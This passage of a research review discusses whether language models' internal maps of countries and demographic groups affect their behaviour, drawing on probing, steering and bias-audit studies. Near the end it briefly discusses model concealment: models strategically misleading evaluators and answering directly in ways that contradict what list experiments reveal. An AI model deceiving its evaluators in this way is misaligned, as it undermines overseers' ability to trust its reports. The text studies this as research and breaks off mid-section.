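A map of countries could match surveys closely and still have no influence on anything a model does. Three standards of evidence help to judge whether it does, and each is harder to meet than the one before:

- Readable: a researcher can recover the structure from the model's answers or activations.
- Predictive: the structure predicts the model's behaviour on a task that played no part in building the map.
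- Causal: changing the structure changes the behaviour, in the direction the structure implies.

Most results on countries meet only the first standard. Arif and colleagues' study is a partial exception, because naming a country improved the advice more when the name moved the activations further. People's judgements of social groups meet the second standard, since people cooperate more with groups they see as closer to their own.

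### Information that is present but unused

A tiny network could store two numbers for each country, wealth and latitude, and compute a credit rating as 3 × wealth + 0 × latitude.

| Country | Wealth | Latitude | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 12 |

A probe could read latitude perfectly, and a map of the stored numbers would put A closer to C (2 units) than to B (4 units). Yet the network gives A and B the same rating, and changing a country's latitude never changes its rating. Meeting the second standard doesn't guarantee meeting the third either. If the richer countries in a sample also lay further north, latitude would predict the ratings without affecting them.

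Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how far this can go. They study networks with two layers and no nonlinear steps, which compute

output = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, and W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights in the two layers. The numbers between the layers, W₁x, correspond to a language model's activations. Now take any invertible table Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because Q⁻¹ cancels Q, but the distances between items in the middle usually change.

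Suppose three items have middle-layer positions A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2), so A's nearest neighbour is B. If the first layer multiplies the first number by 4, B moves to (4, 0) and A's nearest neighbour becomes C. If the second layer then divides that number by 4, every output stays the same.

Braun and colleagues prove that such networks allow almost any arrangement in the middle layer. In one example, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and they arranged the items' middle-layer positions in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. In a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, they made the activations for 1,024 training images resemble a picture of two elephants without changing the network's label for any training image. They also added units with arbitrary inputs and outgoing weights of zero, like latitude in the credit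 example. These units change the similarity matrix but not the output.

An important exception is networks whose output suffers least when random noise disturbs their weights. These networks have only one possible similarity matrix, which the task determines. Resistance to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not have this effect. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights may push networks towards this kind of resistance to noise in the weights. The arrangement in a language model is therefore probably not arbitrary, and the agreement between different models about nouns and countries also supports this. But the proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, and nobody yet knows how tightly training constrains the arrangement in a large language model.

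*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that similar representations guarantee similar function. But it defines similarity much more strictly, based on how well a representation allows the whole input to be reconstructed. Representations that are similar in this sense offer the same information for any task that depends on the input. However, this describes what later layers could compute, and a network may not use all the information available to it.

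### Predicting behaviour on other tasks

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests whether the overall shape of a model's country map predicts how well it serves users from unfamiliar cultures. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes the method. The researchers asked eight models the same question about each of 170 countries and recorded the probability of every possible answer. They repeated this in nine domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency. The models never compared countries directly; two countries count as similar in a domain if their answer probabilities are alike.

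For each map, effective rank measures how many distinct patterns of answers there are, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree. Religion should score low on both, because a few religions dominate and divide countries into separate blocs. Currency should have a high effective rank and little agreement, since most countries have their own. Food should score high on both, because countries have local dishes but share many staples.

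As a benchmark, 80 people in 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. Judged against this benchmark, all eight models wrongly treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine were unique to it. Llama-8B matched the human ranking best, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

To test whether the structure predicts a model's behaviour, the researchers had six models recommend recipes in 1,200 conversations. GPT-4o simulated the users, using personas based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and an automated judge scored the conversations. The Llama models, which had done well on structure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. The Gemma models did worse, although they had scored well on an older benchmark of cultural facts. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample without knowing which models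 had produced it, and their rankings were similar to the judge's. However, they found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

The structure predicts behaviour on a different task, but the evidence is weak because the comparison is between only six models, despite the 1,200 conversations. A rank correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The Llama models may also be better at asking questions for reasons unrelated to their country maps.

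The two scores also depend only on the overall pattern of the matrix, not on which countries are neighbours. If Norway and Nigeria swapped places on the map, both scores would stay the same. The result therefore doesn't show that a model gives better help when it places the right countries near each other.

Another study of recipes, *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026), did consider distances between countries. It examined how models adapt dishes to other cultures. When people do this, their recipes diverge more if the two countries are culturally further apart. The models' recipes showed no such correlation. The distances came from outside the models, so the models' own maps might still have predicted their recipes. But the study also found that the models' internal representations preserved cultural information only weakly, which makes this less likely.

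### Internal structure and exaggerated correlations

A study of personality links activations and answers more closely. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it predict that student's answers to the other six. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, half of them trained to follow instructions.

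The questionnaires measure 16 traits, which form 120 pairs. For each model, the team compared the correlations between traits in its predictions with those in the students' own answers, and summarised the comparison as a slope. A slope of 1 means that the model's correlations are as strong as the students', while a slope of 1.5 means that a difference of 0.2 between two of the students' correlations typically becomes 0.3 in the model. The slope was 0.52 for the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model and 1.53 for the largest. Noise in the students' answers weakens their correlations, but after correcting for this, the slopes were still 1.19 to 1.39 in the models with at least 7 billion parameters. The larger models therefore exaggerate how closely traits go together, much as models exaggerate the differences between social groups.

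Hsu and colleagues found a direction for each trait inside each model by taking the average activations for the prompts that scored highest on the trait and subtracting the average for those that scored lowest. They checked whether traits that correlate in people have similar directions. In the largest instruction-trained Qwen model, the angles between directions matched the human correlations at 0.66. In the seven models without instruction training, the match was never above 0.14.

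Across all 14 models, those whose directions better matched the human correlations tended to give more exaggerated answers (r = 0.68), and model size did not explain this. The link was strong among the instruction-trained models (0.90) but nearly absent among the others (0.17). The largest Qwen model without instruction training also exaggerated (slope 1.28), although its directions matched the human correlations at only 0.13. So a model can exaggerate without having this structure, or at least without having it in a form the method detects.

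The team also pushed the activations along trait directions. The resulting changes in the answers resembled the human correlations in one run (r = 0.28, p = 0.009), but the resemblance was not significant in another run that used a different kind of direction (r = 0.14, p = 0.216). Hsu and colleagues call these interventions exploratory and do not claim that the directions cause the exaggeration. Their study meets the second standard but not the third.

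### Changing the country's name in the prompt

The simplest way to test whether countries affect a model's behaviour is to change only the country's name. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) does this with sentences that already determine the right answer. For example, one sentence says that a country announced an ambitious policy but its funding claims collapsed when partners tried to verify them. A model asked about diplomatic credibility should answer "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

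The team wrote about 1,000 sentences for each of four country tasks: diplomatic credibility, breaches of international law, resilience in humanitarian crises and overall sentiment. They tested 16 models in English, Russian and Chinese with four prompt styles. These tests and similar ones on politicians and companies produced 1.9 billion data points. The models favoured Western and wealthier countries over those of the Global South. Larger models showed more bias, while instruction training reduced it. Prompts in Chinese or Russian did not remove the preference for the West.

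The audit's scores show the direction of the bias more clearly than its size. For each sentence, the team calculated

score = (s − μ) / σ

where s is the model's result for one country, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over all countries. If the average result is 0.980 and the standard deviation is 0.002, a country at 0.984 gets a score of +2, although the model treats it almost exactly like the others. A country's score could therefore be consistently high or low in sentences where its name hardly matters to the final answer.

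An experiment with policy endorsements found a similar divide. Four models rated the same economic and security policies, each randomly described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave substantially lower ratings to policies with Chinese or Russian support. DeepSeek mostly did not, but when the prompt also asked for a short justification, it rated them sharply lower too. Asking for a justification reduced the gap in Gemini's ratings and hardly affected the gap for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. In the justifications, Western support was often treated as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of risks such as surveillance.

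Both experiments show that a country's name affects the output, but not that its position on a similarity map does. A model might have learned a separate response to each country, in which case Russia's closeness to China there would play no part in how the model treats either of them.

A researcher could get closer to an answer by predicting how a model treats each country from how it treats the country's neighbours on the judged map. If y_j is the audit score of country j and d_ij is the map distance between countries i and j, a simple prediction is

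predicted y_i = Σ_j w_ij y_j / Σ_j w_ij, with w_ij = e^(−d_ij)

where the sums leave out country i itself. Suppose that a country has just two neighbours, one at distance 1 with a score of +0.4 and one at distance 2 with a score of −0.2. The weights are 0.37 and 0.14, and the predicted score is about +0.24. The map would have to do better than the same calculation with only region and income per head, because the audit favours rich Western countries and almost any sensible map would capture some of that.

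### Moving words along a scale

The clearest case of an intervention that follows the structure involves ordinary words. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) examines the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. It builds a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, by averaging the differences within ten pairs of opposites, then measures where 301 words fall along each direction. The correlation between these positions and Americans' ratings of the same words ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales.

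The directions overlap much as human ratings do. People who rate a word as beautiful tend to rate it as kind too, and the model's directions for beauty and kindness partly align. Across all pairs of scales, the cosine between the two directions and the correlation between the two sets of human ratings were themselves correlated at 0.76.

Next, the team moved one word at a time along one scale and asked the model about the others. In their example, they pushed "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked whether the model associated it more with "kind" or "cruel". The push made "kind" more likely. Geometry predicts how far the word should move on the second scale. If w is the word's list of numbers, c the size of the push, and d_f and d_g the two directions, each of length 1, then

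(w + c·d_f) · d_g − w · d_g = c × cos(d_f, d_g)

With a push of 0.35 times the word's length, the word moves 0.105 on a scale whose cosine with the first is 0.3, but only 0.0175 on one whose cosine is 0.05. (The team then restored the word's original length, which changes these figures slightly.)

The answers also changed, which the arithmetic alone did not guarantee. The change grew steadily with the cosine in all three sizes of Gemma 3. For the most closely aligned scales, it averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and less in the larger two. Pushes of the same size had little effect on scales with cosines near zero, which serve as a control.

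Kozlowski and colleagues' study therefore meets the third standard for the meanings of common words. All their questions were about associations, so the results don't show that the pushes would affect an unrelated task. They also changed only the model's input, whereas Arif and colleagues recorded countries' activations in the middle layers.

If countries behave like these words, moving Brazil towards "rich" would probably also change how safe or democratic the model rates it, to the extent that those directions overlap. The overlap is part of what the words mean to people, so removing it may be a poor way to isolate wealth. When the team tried a standard method for removing it, the correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%.

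### Demographic groups in Mistral-7B

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applies all three kinds of test to social groups in one model, and the results are much less encouraging. It covers 169 American groups that each combine two attributes, such as race and religion (Asian Hindus) or age and party (Democrats aged 18 to 29). There are six such pairs of attributes.

The real distances between groups come from the Pew American Trends Panel, a large opinion survey. For each pair of groups, Robbani averaged the Wasserstein distance between their answers over up to 300 questions. It measures what share of one group's answers would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to match the other group's. If 10% of the answers would have to move one step, the distance is 0.1.

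To get the model's distances, Robbani used four prompts that describe a member of each group and recorded Mistral-7B's activations at 1,089 locations. Of these, 1,024 are attention heads (32 in each of the model's 32 layers), which are small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The rest are between layers or at the output of another component in each layer.

Some locations in the model arrange the groups much as the survey does. After correction for choosing the best of many locations, the correlation reached 0.63 for age with party and for education with income, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for race with religion. The attention heads usually matched the survey better than the activations between layers, which combine the output of many components. One head in layer 11 matched significantly for all six types. Part of the match comes from the words in the prompts,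 since "high school" and "some college" resemble each other as phrases. Controlling for this lowered the head's correlation for education with income from 0.67 to 0.35, but four of the other types stayed between 0.37 and 0.59. The overall pattern also appeared in a second family of models.

The model's answers hardly depend on the group named in the prompt. Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, for example changing a young Democrat into an older Republican, and measured how much closer the predicted answers came to the new group's real ones. The average gain was about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B also barely responded to the change. These figures use the probabilities of the answer letters, so free-text answers might depend more on the group.

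For the third result, Robbani used activation patching, which here means copying activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. If the copied activations matter, the model's answers to the second prompt should move towards the first group's real answers. The main version replaced the output of all 32 heads in a layer at the words that state the identity. Robbani tested 12 pairs of groups for each type, with 20 questions per pair.

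The table compares the match at the layer 11 head with the effects of these interventions:

| Type of group | Match, group described alone | Match, with an opinion question | Gain from replacing the whole identity | p, patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | .67 | .39 | 0.0165 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | .67 | .10 | 0.0194 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | .60 | .23 | 0.0020 | 0.15 |
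| Race and party | .59 | .17 | 0.0032 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | .47 | .24 | 0.0176 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | .33 | .49 | 0.0026 | 0.27 |

Identities that combine race with ideology are the only type with an effect that remains significant after correction for multiple tests. For these identities, patching layer 11 achieved 42% of the gain from replacing the whole identity, although their match with the survey is one of the weakest. Identities that combine education with income have one of the strongest matches but show no clear effect at any layer. Robbani concludes that an arrangement's accuracy is separate from its causal role.

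That is right in principle, as the credit-rating network shows, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. In three of the six types, replacing the whole identity gained only 0.002 to 0.003, so patching had almost no effect to reproduce. The accurate arrangement of education and income also nearly disappears once the prompt contains an opinion question, with the match falling to .10, which leaves little of it for the model to use when it answers. Robbani points out that the match does not predict the patching effects even when both come from prompts with a question. With only six types, though, a moderate relationship could easily be missed.

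Patching the layer 11 head alone never moved the answers significantly in the right direction. For race with religion, it moved them in the wrong direction relative to a random head in all 12 pairs. So a location that arranges groups accurately can still be a poor place to intervene.

For the fourth result, Robbani trained probes on the accurate location, a single head, to predict each group's answers. Their predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. But a baseline that averaged other groups' real answers to the same question did much better. For age with party, the error was 0.300 for the model's answers, 0.211 for the best probe and 0.133 for the baseline. The probes had mostly learned how Americans in general answer each question, and they recovered almost none of the order of the groups on individual questions. Their correlations were between −0.05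 and 0.07, while survey noise would allow more than 0.8.

An arrangement can therefore be accurate on average over hundreds of questions but of little use for predicting the answer to any one of them. Likewise, a map that groups the Nordic countries together could be accurate overall but useless for predicting whether a model will treat Norway and Sweden alike in a question about oil.

### Moving one country's representation towards another's

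None of these studies shifts a model's representation of one country towards that of another and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Arif and colleagues intervene on statements about customs, though they report that other researchers have causally manipulated cultural information in models. A direct test would combine the activations from Arif and colleagues' study with the similarity ratings.

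Take Brazil and Portugal. The researcher first averages the activations at each country's name over the same 200 situations, giving m_Brazil and m_Portugal. Then, whenever the model processes the name "Brazil", the researcher changes its activations h to

h′ = h + α(m_Portugal − m_Brazil)

Setting α = 0 changes nothing, and at α = 1 the model may answer as if the prompt contained "Portugal", which would show that the activations identify the country but would not tell us about similarity. Steps of 0.25 or 0.5 are more informative, as long as the model still gives Brasília as the capital of Brazil.

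The first thing to check is the similarity ratings. If the shift moves Brazil on the model's map, its ratings with the other 73 countries should move towards Portugal's. For each of these countries k, let Δ_k be the change in Brazil's rating and g_k the original gap between Portugal's rating and Brazil's. The share of the gap that the shift closes is

β = Σ_k Δ_k g_k / Σ_k g_k²

For example, suppose the original rating is 5 for Brazil and Spain and 8 for Portugal and Spain. If the shift raises the Brazil-Spain rating to 6, it closes a third of the gap for Spain. The original ratings of Brazil have to come from separate runs for Δ and g. Otherwise a rating that was low by chance would make both numbers larger, and β would be positive even if the shift did nothing.

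The second check is an unrelated task, such as the diplomatic-credibility sentences or the policy endorsements. The researcher should first replace "Brazil" with "Portugal" in the text itself to see how much the answers can change. If they don't change, this pair can't test anything and another is needed. Robbani's experiment shows that adding questions doesn't make up for having few pairs, since 12 pairs gave little statistical power however many questions each one had. Fifty or more pairs of countries would be a better target.

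Any large disturbance may change a model's answers, so the obvious control is a push of the same length in a random direction. This control is fairly easy to beat, because a random push will hardly move a country along any scale the model uses. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, so the cosine between a random direction and any meaningful one is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A harder control is to push Brazil by the difference between two other countries, such as Kenya and Norway, scaled to the same length. This direction is also a meaningful one, but it shouldn't bring Brazil closer to Portugal in particular.

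The comparison should include the direction of the changes as well as their size. In one of Robbani's controls, copying activations with their numbers shuffled changed the answers twice as much as copying the real ones, but not in a consistent direction.

Shifting the model's activations by the full difference between two countries changes everything it associates with them at once. To test the map, the researcher could find the direction in the activations that best predicts one of its axes, such as political alignment, and shift Brazil's activations only along that direction. According to the map, Brazil's similarity ratings should then rise with countries at one end of the axis and fall with those at the other. If the answers on policy endorsements also moved as the axis implies, the model would be using the same information to compare countries and to treat them differently. If only the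 ratings moved, the structure would affect comparisons but perhaps little else.

If the shift changed nothing, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might not use the structure, or it might use copies of the same information in other layers. Applying the shift to several layers at once would help distinguish these explanations.

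## Whether the structure agrees with what the model says when asked

Researchers can compare a map built from a model's similarity ratings with the model's answers to direct questions. For example, if the ratings place Brazil nearer to Portugal than to India, they can ask the model which of the two Brazil is more like. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have made this comparison for a large set of countries. Researchers have compared direct and indirect questions on related subjects, including a Dutch youth language, political stereotypes, peoples who live across borders, and survey opinions. The two kinds of answer often agree in direction but seldom match closely, and several of the mismatches have ordinary explanations.

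### Asking about the same relation

A direct assertion such as "Brazil is more like Portugal than like India" describes one relation in the map built from the model's similarity ratings. For a fair comparison, the ratings and the direct question must both concern overall similarity and use the same country names, language and list of countries. If the ratings concern overall similarity but the direct question is whether two countries are allies, a mismatch shows only that alliance and similarity are different.

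Statements can fill a matrix too. For country i and two others, j and k, the researcher asks whether i is more like j than like k, and records the probability of "yes". Some models lean towards "yes" whatever the statement, so the researcher should also ask the reverse and combine the two:

p = [P(yes to "more like j than k") + 1 − P(yes to "more like k than j")] / 2

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, p is 0.7. The average of p over many third countries k measures how similar i is to j, and averaging this with the similarity of j to i gives one number per pair. Using 20 third countries per pair instead of all 73 reduces the 202,575 possible comparisons among 75 countries to 55,500, or 111,000 questions with the reversed statements.

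This method makes each country's similarities to all the others average 0.5, even if the model rates that country as unlike all of them. Before correlating the two matrices, the researcher should therefore treat the ratings the same way, converting the rating for each pair of countries i and j into the share of third countries that i resembles less than it resembles j.

### Correcting for noise

Because noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate, a researcher who knows their reliabilities can estimate how closely they would match without it. Suppose that each measure consists of a stable part and an error, and that the errors have nothing to do with each other. The errors then add to the spread of each measure but not to what the two share, so

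observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities, the share of each measure's variation that is stable. Dividing by the square root recovers the true correlation. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation.

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the direct assertions 0.5, the highest correlation a researcher can expect to observe is √0.40, or about 0.63. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.45 by 0.63 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.71. The correction raises the variation the two matrices seem to share from 20% to about half, so noise explains a good part of this mismatch but not all of it.

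The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliabilities. It would be 0.80 if the direct assertions had a reliability of 0.4, and 0.65 if they had a reliability of 0.6. Estimating reliability by repeating identical prompts overstates it, and might give 0.98 for both measures and a corrected correlation of only 0.46.

The correction also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which may not hold. If the similar names of Iran and Iraq raise both their similarity rating and the probability that the model calls them alike, the shared error counts as agreement. Corrected correlations can exceed 1, which is a sign that an assumption has failed or that a reliability estimate is too low.

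### Attitudes to Straattaal and political stereotypes

Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch spoken by young people, with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* tested how strongly people and models link it with migrants. The researchers gave 83 people an Implicit Association Test, in which they sorted words and first names with two keys as fast as they could. Someone who links Straattaal with migrants should be faster when its words share a key with names like Samira than when they share one with names like Laura. The participants also rated Straattaal and Standard Dutch on a 100-point slider running from "without migration background" to "with migration background".

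As a group, people made the link on both measures. Their speed test scores averaged 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, and they placed Straattaal 45 points nearer the migrant end than Standard Dutch. But individuals who made the link strongly on one measure were hardly more likely to do so on the other (the correlation was 0.19 and not statistically significant).

The models couldn't do a speed test. Instead, they assigned each of 75 Straattaal words and their Standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, and a score of 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype. They also did the slider task:

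| Model | Word-to-name score | Slider gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 49.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −17.5 |

The two measures correlated at 0.58 when the word task did not name the language varieties or the groups. When it named them, the correlation was higher, and the paper gives it as 0.67 in one part and 0.73 in another. Gemma 3 12B was the clear exception, because it tended to give Straattaal words to migrant names but its slider ratings showed no significant link.

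The two correlations describe different things, so they don't show that models are more consistent than people. The human correlation is across individuals, while the model correlation is across seven models, each answering as a Straattaal speaker, as a non-speaker and with no instruction. The instruction to answer as a speaker lowered both scores, which creates a correlation by itself. The models' scores also average many prompts, whereas each person took the speed test only once. If both human measures had a reliability of 0.5, for example, the correlation of 0.19 would be 0.38 without measurement error.

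The researchers also had 40 people do the models' word task. In 100 of 160 tests, the participants sorted every word according to the stereotype, probably because they noticed the two categories and applied a rule. Their scores did not correlate significantly with their slider ratings. The researchers therefore doubt that the word task measures the same thing in people and models, or that it reveals an automatic attitude in either. They suggest that both tasks may simply draw on the same learned associations in a model. If so, the agreement between the tasks supports mapping, because some of the structure stays the same when the task changes.

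Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *The Hidden Bias*, report similar agreement for political stereotypes. They gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. In one condition, the models answered in English as, for example, a "Czech speaking person". In the other, they answered in Czech with no assigned identity. The researchers measured how far each condition moved a model from its usual position, on axes from −1 (left or libertarian) to 1 (right or authoritarian).

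For six of the eight models, playing a speaker of another language and answering in that language mostly shifted positions in the same direction, with the second often shifting them further. GPT-4.1-mini moved 0.26 to the right and 0.35 towards authoritarian positions when playing a Czech speaker, and 0.49 and 0.57 when answering in Czech. The other two, both Gemini 2.0 models, behaved differently. Gemini-2.0-flash, for example, hardly moved when playing a French speaker but moved 0.24 to the right and 0.22 towards authoritarian positions when answering in French.

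The agreement shows less than Löhr and colleagues claim when they read it as a degree of "awareness" that models have of their own biases. The model is not asked in either condition what French or Czech speakers believe, so neither condition yields a direct assertion of the stereotype. A model could also shift in the same direction for every European language. The signs would then agree even if the model ranked the languages quite differently in the two conditions. Subtracting each condition's average shift and correlating what remains would test for this.

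### Direct answers that differ from narratives and choices

*Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) asked a model whether the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand, who are branches of one people, share the same culture. The model answered yes, but when asked separately to describe that culture, it denied any connection across the border.

The example comes from a larger test of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border. For each people, the researchers wrote 11 open questions in English and Chinese and paired each with a yes-or-no question about the same fact. Another model scored the open answers from 4 to 12, giving low scores to those that confined the people to a single country. Scores were not significantly higher when the yes-or-no answer was correct (8.50 on average) than when it was wrong (8.35, p = 0.696), and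 three further models also showed no significant difference. This suggests that knowledge of the fact did not determine the narrative.

This rules out a large effect but not a small one. Judging by the p-value, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9 points. Models also gave the same yes-or-no answer three times running in only 83.6% of cases, and this noise would make any real difference look smaller. Most of the low-scoring narratives are easier to explain than the Hani case. A yes-or-no question tests whether a claim is true, while an open question lets the model choose what to mention, so a description of the Hani that never mentions Thailand is incomplete but not contradictory.

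Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, used a more exact measure and found a mismatch. They asked three open models questions from the World Values Survey on behalf of a typical respondent from each country. In one version, the model picked an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each option. In the other, the model wrote what percentage of the country's people would choose each option. The most likely option differed between the two versions for 37% of the questions.

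The paper calls the written percentages the model's "knowledge" and the option probabilities its "behaviour". These names are too strong, since writing percentages is also behaviour. The two tasks also differ, because the model gives a whole distribution in the first and a single answer in the second. And because the written percentages were flatter than real opinion, some of the mismatches may be trivial. For example, a model might write 27%, 26%, 24% and 23% for four options but pick the second with a probability of 0.9. This would count as a mismatch in the top answer, even though the written percentages for the first two options are only one point apart.

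A model's answers can also look accurate just because they are spread evenly over the options. When the prompt named no country, the percentages that a model called OLMo wrote matched Mongolia's opinions second best among 66 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolians' answers being spread almost evenly over the options. A model that hedges in the same way when asked directly would match any country with divided opinions, whatever it had learned about that country.

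In an earlier study, *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for preferences behind refusals. Mistral 7B refused to answer when asked which of two countries was "more positive". The researchers trained linear probes on its activations for harmless pairs, such as happy and sad, and then applied the probes to pairs of countries. The probes favoured the European country over the African one in 65.6% of pairs, and the Western country over the Eastern one in 59.7%. The probes favoured Europe in ten of the study's 13 models, mostly by smaller margins.

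These results show that activations for European countries resembled those for positive words more closely. The model's refusal to compare countries does not contradict this, because a refusal does not state that they are equal. As with any probe, the results also do not show whether the model uses this information.

### What happens when Taiwan's name changes

All these comparisons treat the direct assertion as a fixed point, but it can move a long way when the question changes slightly. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked Nvidia's Bolt model whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China (PRC). Ko, who sits in Taiwan's legislature, then replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the form that Taiwan's government uses. These are the probabilities of "yes":

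| Language and script | "Taiwan" | "ROC (Taiwan)" |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, simplified characters | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Chinese, traditional characters | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| English | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The PRC uses simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones. When Ko had the model judge the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC", the model gave it a probability of 0.91 in simplified characters and 0.06 in traditional ones, though the words were the same.

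Random variation can't explain differences this large. Ko reran two pairs of statements unchanged and got identical scores, and comparable statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea got nearly the same scores in every script. Training text is a more likely cause. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan used the PRC's terms 3.7 times as often when written in simplified characters as when written in traditional ones. The longer name also contains a rival claim to statehood, so using it partly suggests the answer.

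None of these probabilities is the model's "real" position on Taiwan. A study that compared a map built from similarity judgements with a single direct question could find agreement or disagreement depending on the name and script it used. It should therefore vary the name and script in both the ratings and the statements, and report the results for each version before averaging them.

### Four explanations of a mismatch

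If the map still disagrees with the model's statements after a researcher has matched the questions as well as possible, the mismatch could come from remaining differences between the questions, noise, training that changed the statements but not the structure, or concealment.

Small changes to the answer options can greatly affect how well a model's stated values match its choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in both tasks, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about values, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forcing a model to choose between values it does not clearly rank probably adds near-random answers.

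When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell instead, to zero or below for many models. The researchers discarded neutral answers, which left few choices to rank for some models that gave many of them. In the matrix of statements about countries, a researcher could avoid this loss by offering "about equally alike" as an answer and counting it as 0.5.

How well people's stated priorities match their revealed ones also depends on the measure used. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated actual responses. The match was close to zero when the researchers measured the responses' qualities from features of the text, but positive when they used other participants' impressions.

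A gap between activations and answers can also arise because the two tests supply different information. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested whether small Llama models could find passages in sermons that mirror each other in form. Probes on the activations scored 0.93 out of 1, while the models scored only 0.17 to 0.18 when prompted. This gap is not clear evidence of unexpressed knowledge, because a method using only the distance between passages in the text scored 0.98. Mirrored passages usually stand close together, and the prompts hid this by listing the candidates in random order. A probe on countries could likewise pick up the spelling of their names or the order of a list.

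Noise is the easiest explanation to test. Using more wordings should make both measures more reliable, and if noise is the whole explanation, the corrected correlation should approach 1.

Ku and colleagues favoured training as the explanation for GPT-4's cautious statements about women and management, but this explanation is harder to test. If it also holds for countries, chat training should change what a model asserts about them while leaving its similarity ratings and activations much as they were. The best test would compare the same model before and after that training, as Sun and colleagues propose for their border peoples. Tang and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison by probing one model in versions with and without safety training. The preference for Western over Eastern countries was almost the same, at 62.2% and 61.3%. But the version with safety training favoured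 Europe over Africa in 56.1% of pairs, compared with 47.6% for the other. Safety training may therefore change some internal preferences and not others, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish this.

A model conceals something when it gives an answer that contradicts information it has because a truthful answer would have unwelcome consequences. This is possible in principle. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites research in which models strategically misled their evaluators, and it borrows the list experiment, a method social scientists use when people may not answer honestly. Each person in one group reads four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with, so nobody has to endorse a particular claim. A second group does the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% of the second group agreed with the sensitive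 statement.

Chupilkin ran each list 100 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. All three models counted more statements when the list included "Mass surveillance can sometimes be justified", and Claude and Gemini also did so for the statements on torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike. When asked directly, Claude answered "no" to all four, while Gemini and GPT-5 said "yes" only to surveillance. Adding the false statement that the Sun rises in the West did not change the counts, so list length alone does not explain the increases.

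Chupilkin does not claim to have found the models' "true beliefs", and the gap between the list results and the direct answers could have other explanations. When the models could rate their agreement from 0 to 100, they agreed at least partly with more of the statements than they had answered "yes" to, so part of the gap comes from the answer format. "Can sometimes be justified" is also a very weak claim, whereas the Sun statement is plainly false. A better control would be a harmless claim of the same form, such as "Closing a road can sometimes be justified". If its list result also differed from the model's direct answer, the method would be producing gaps even for harmless claims.

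The explanations predict different things about when the mismatch should shrink:

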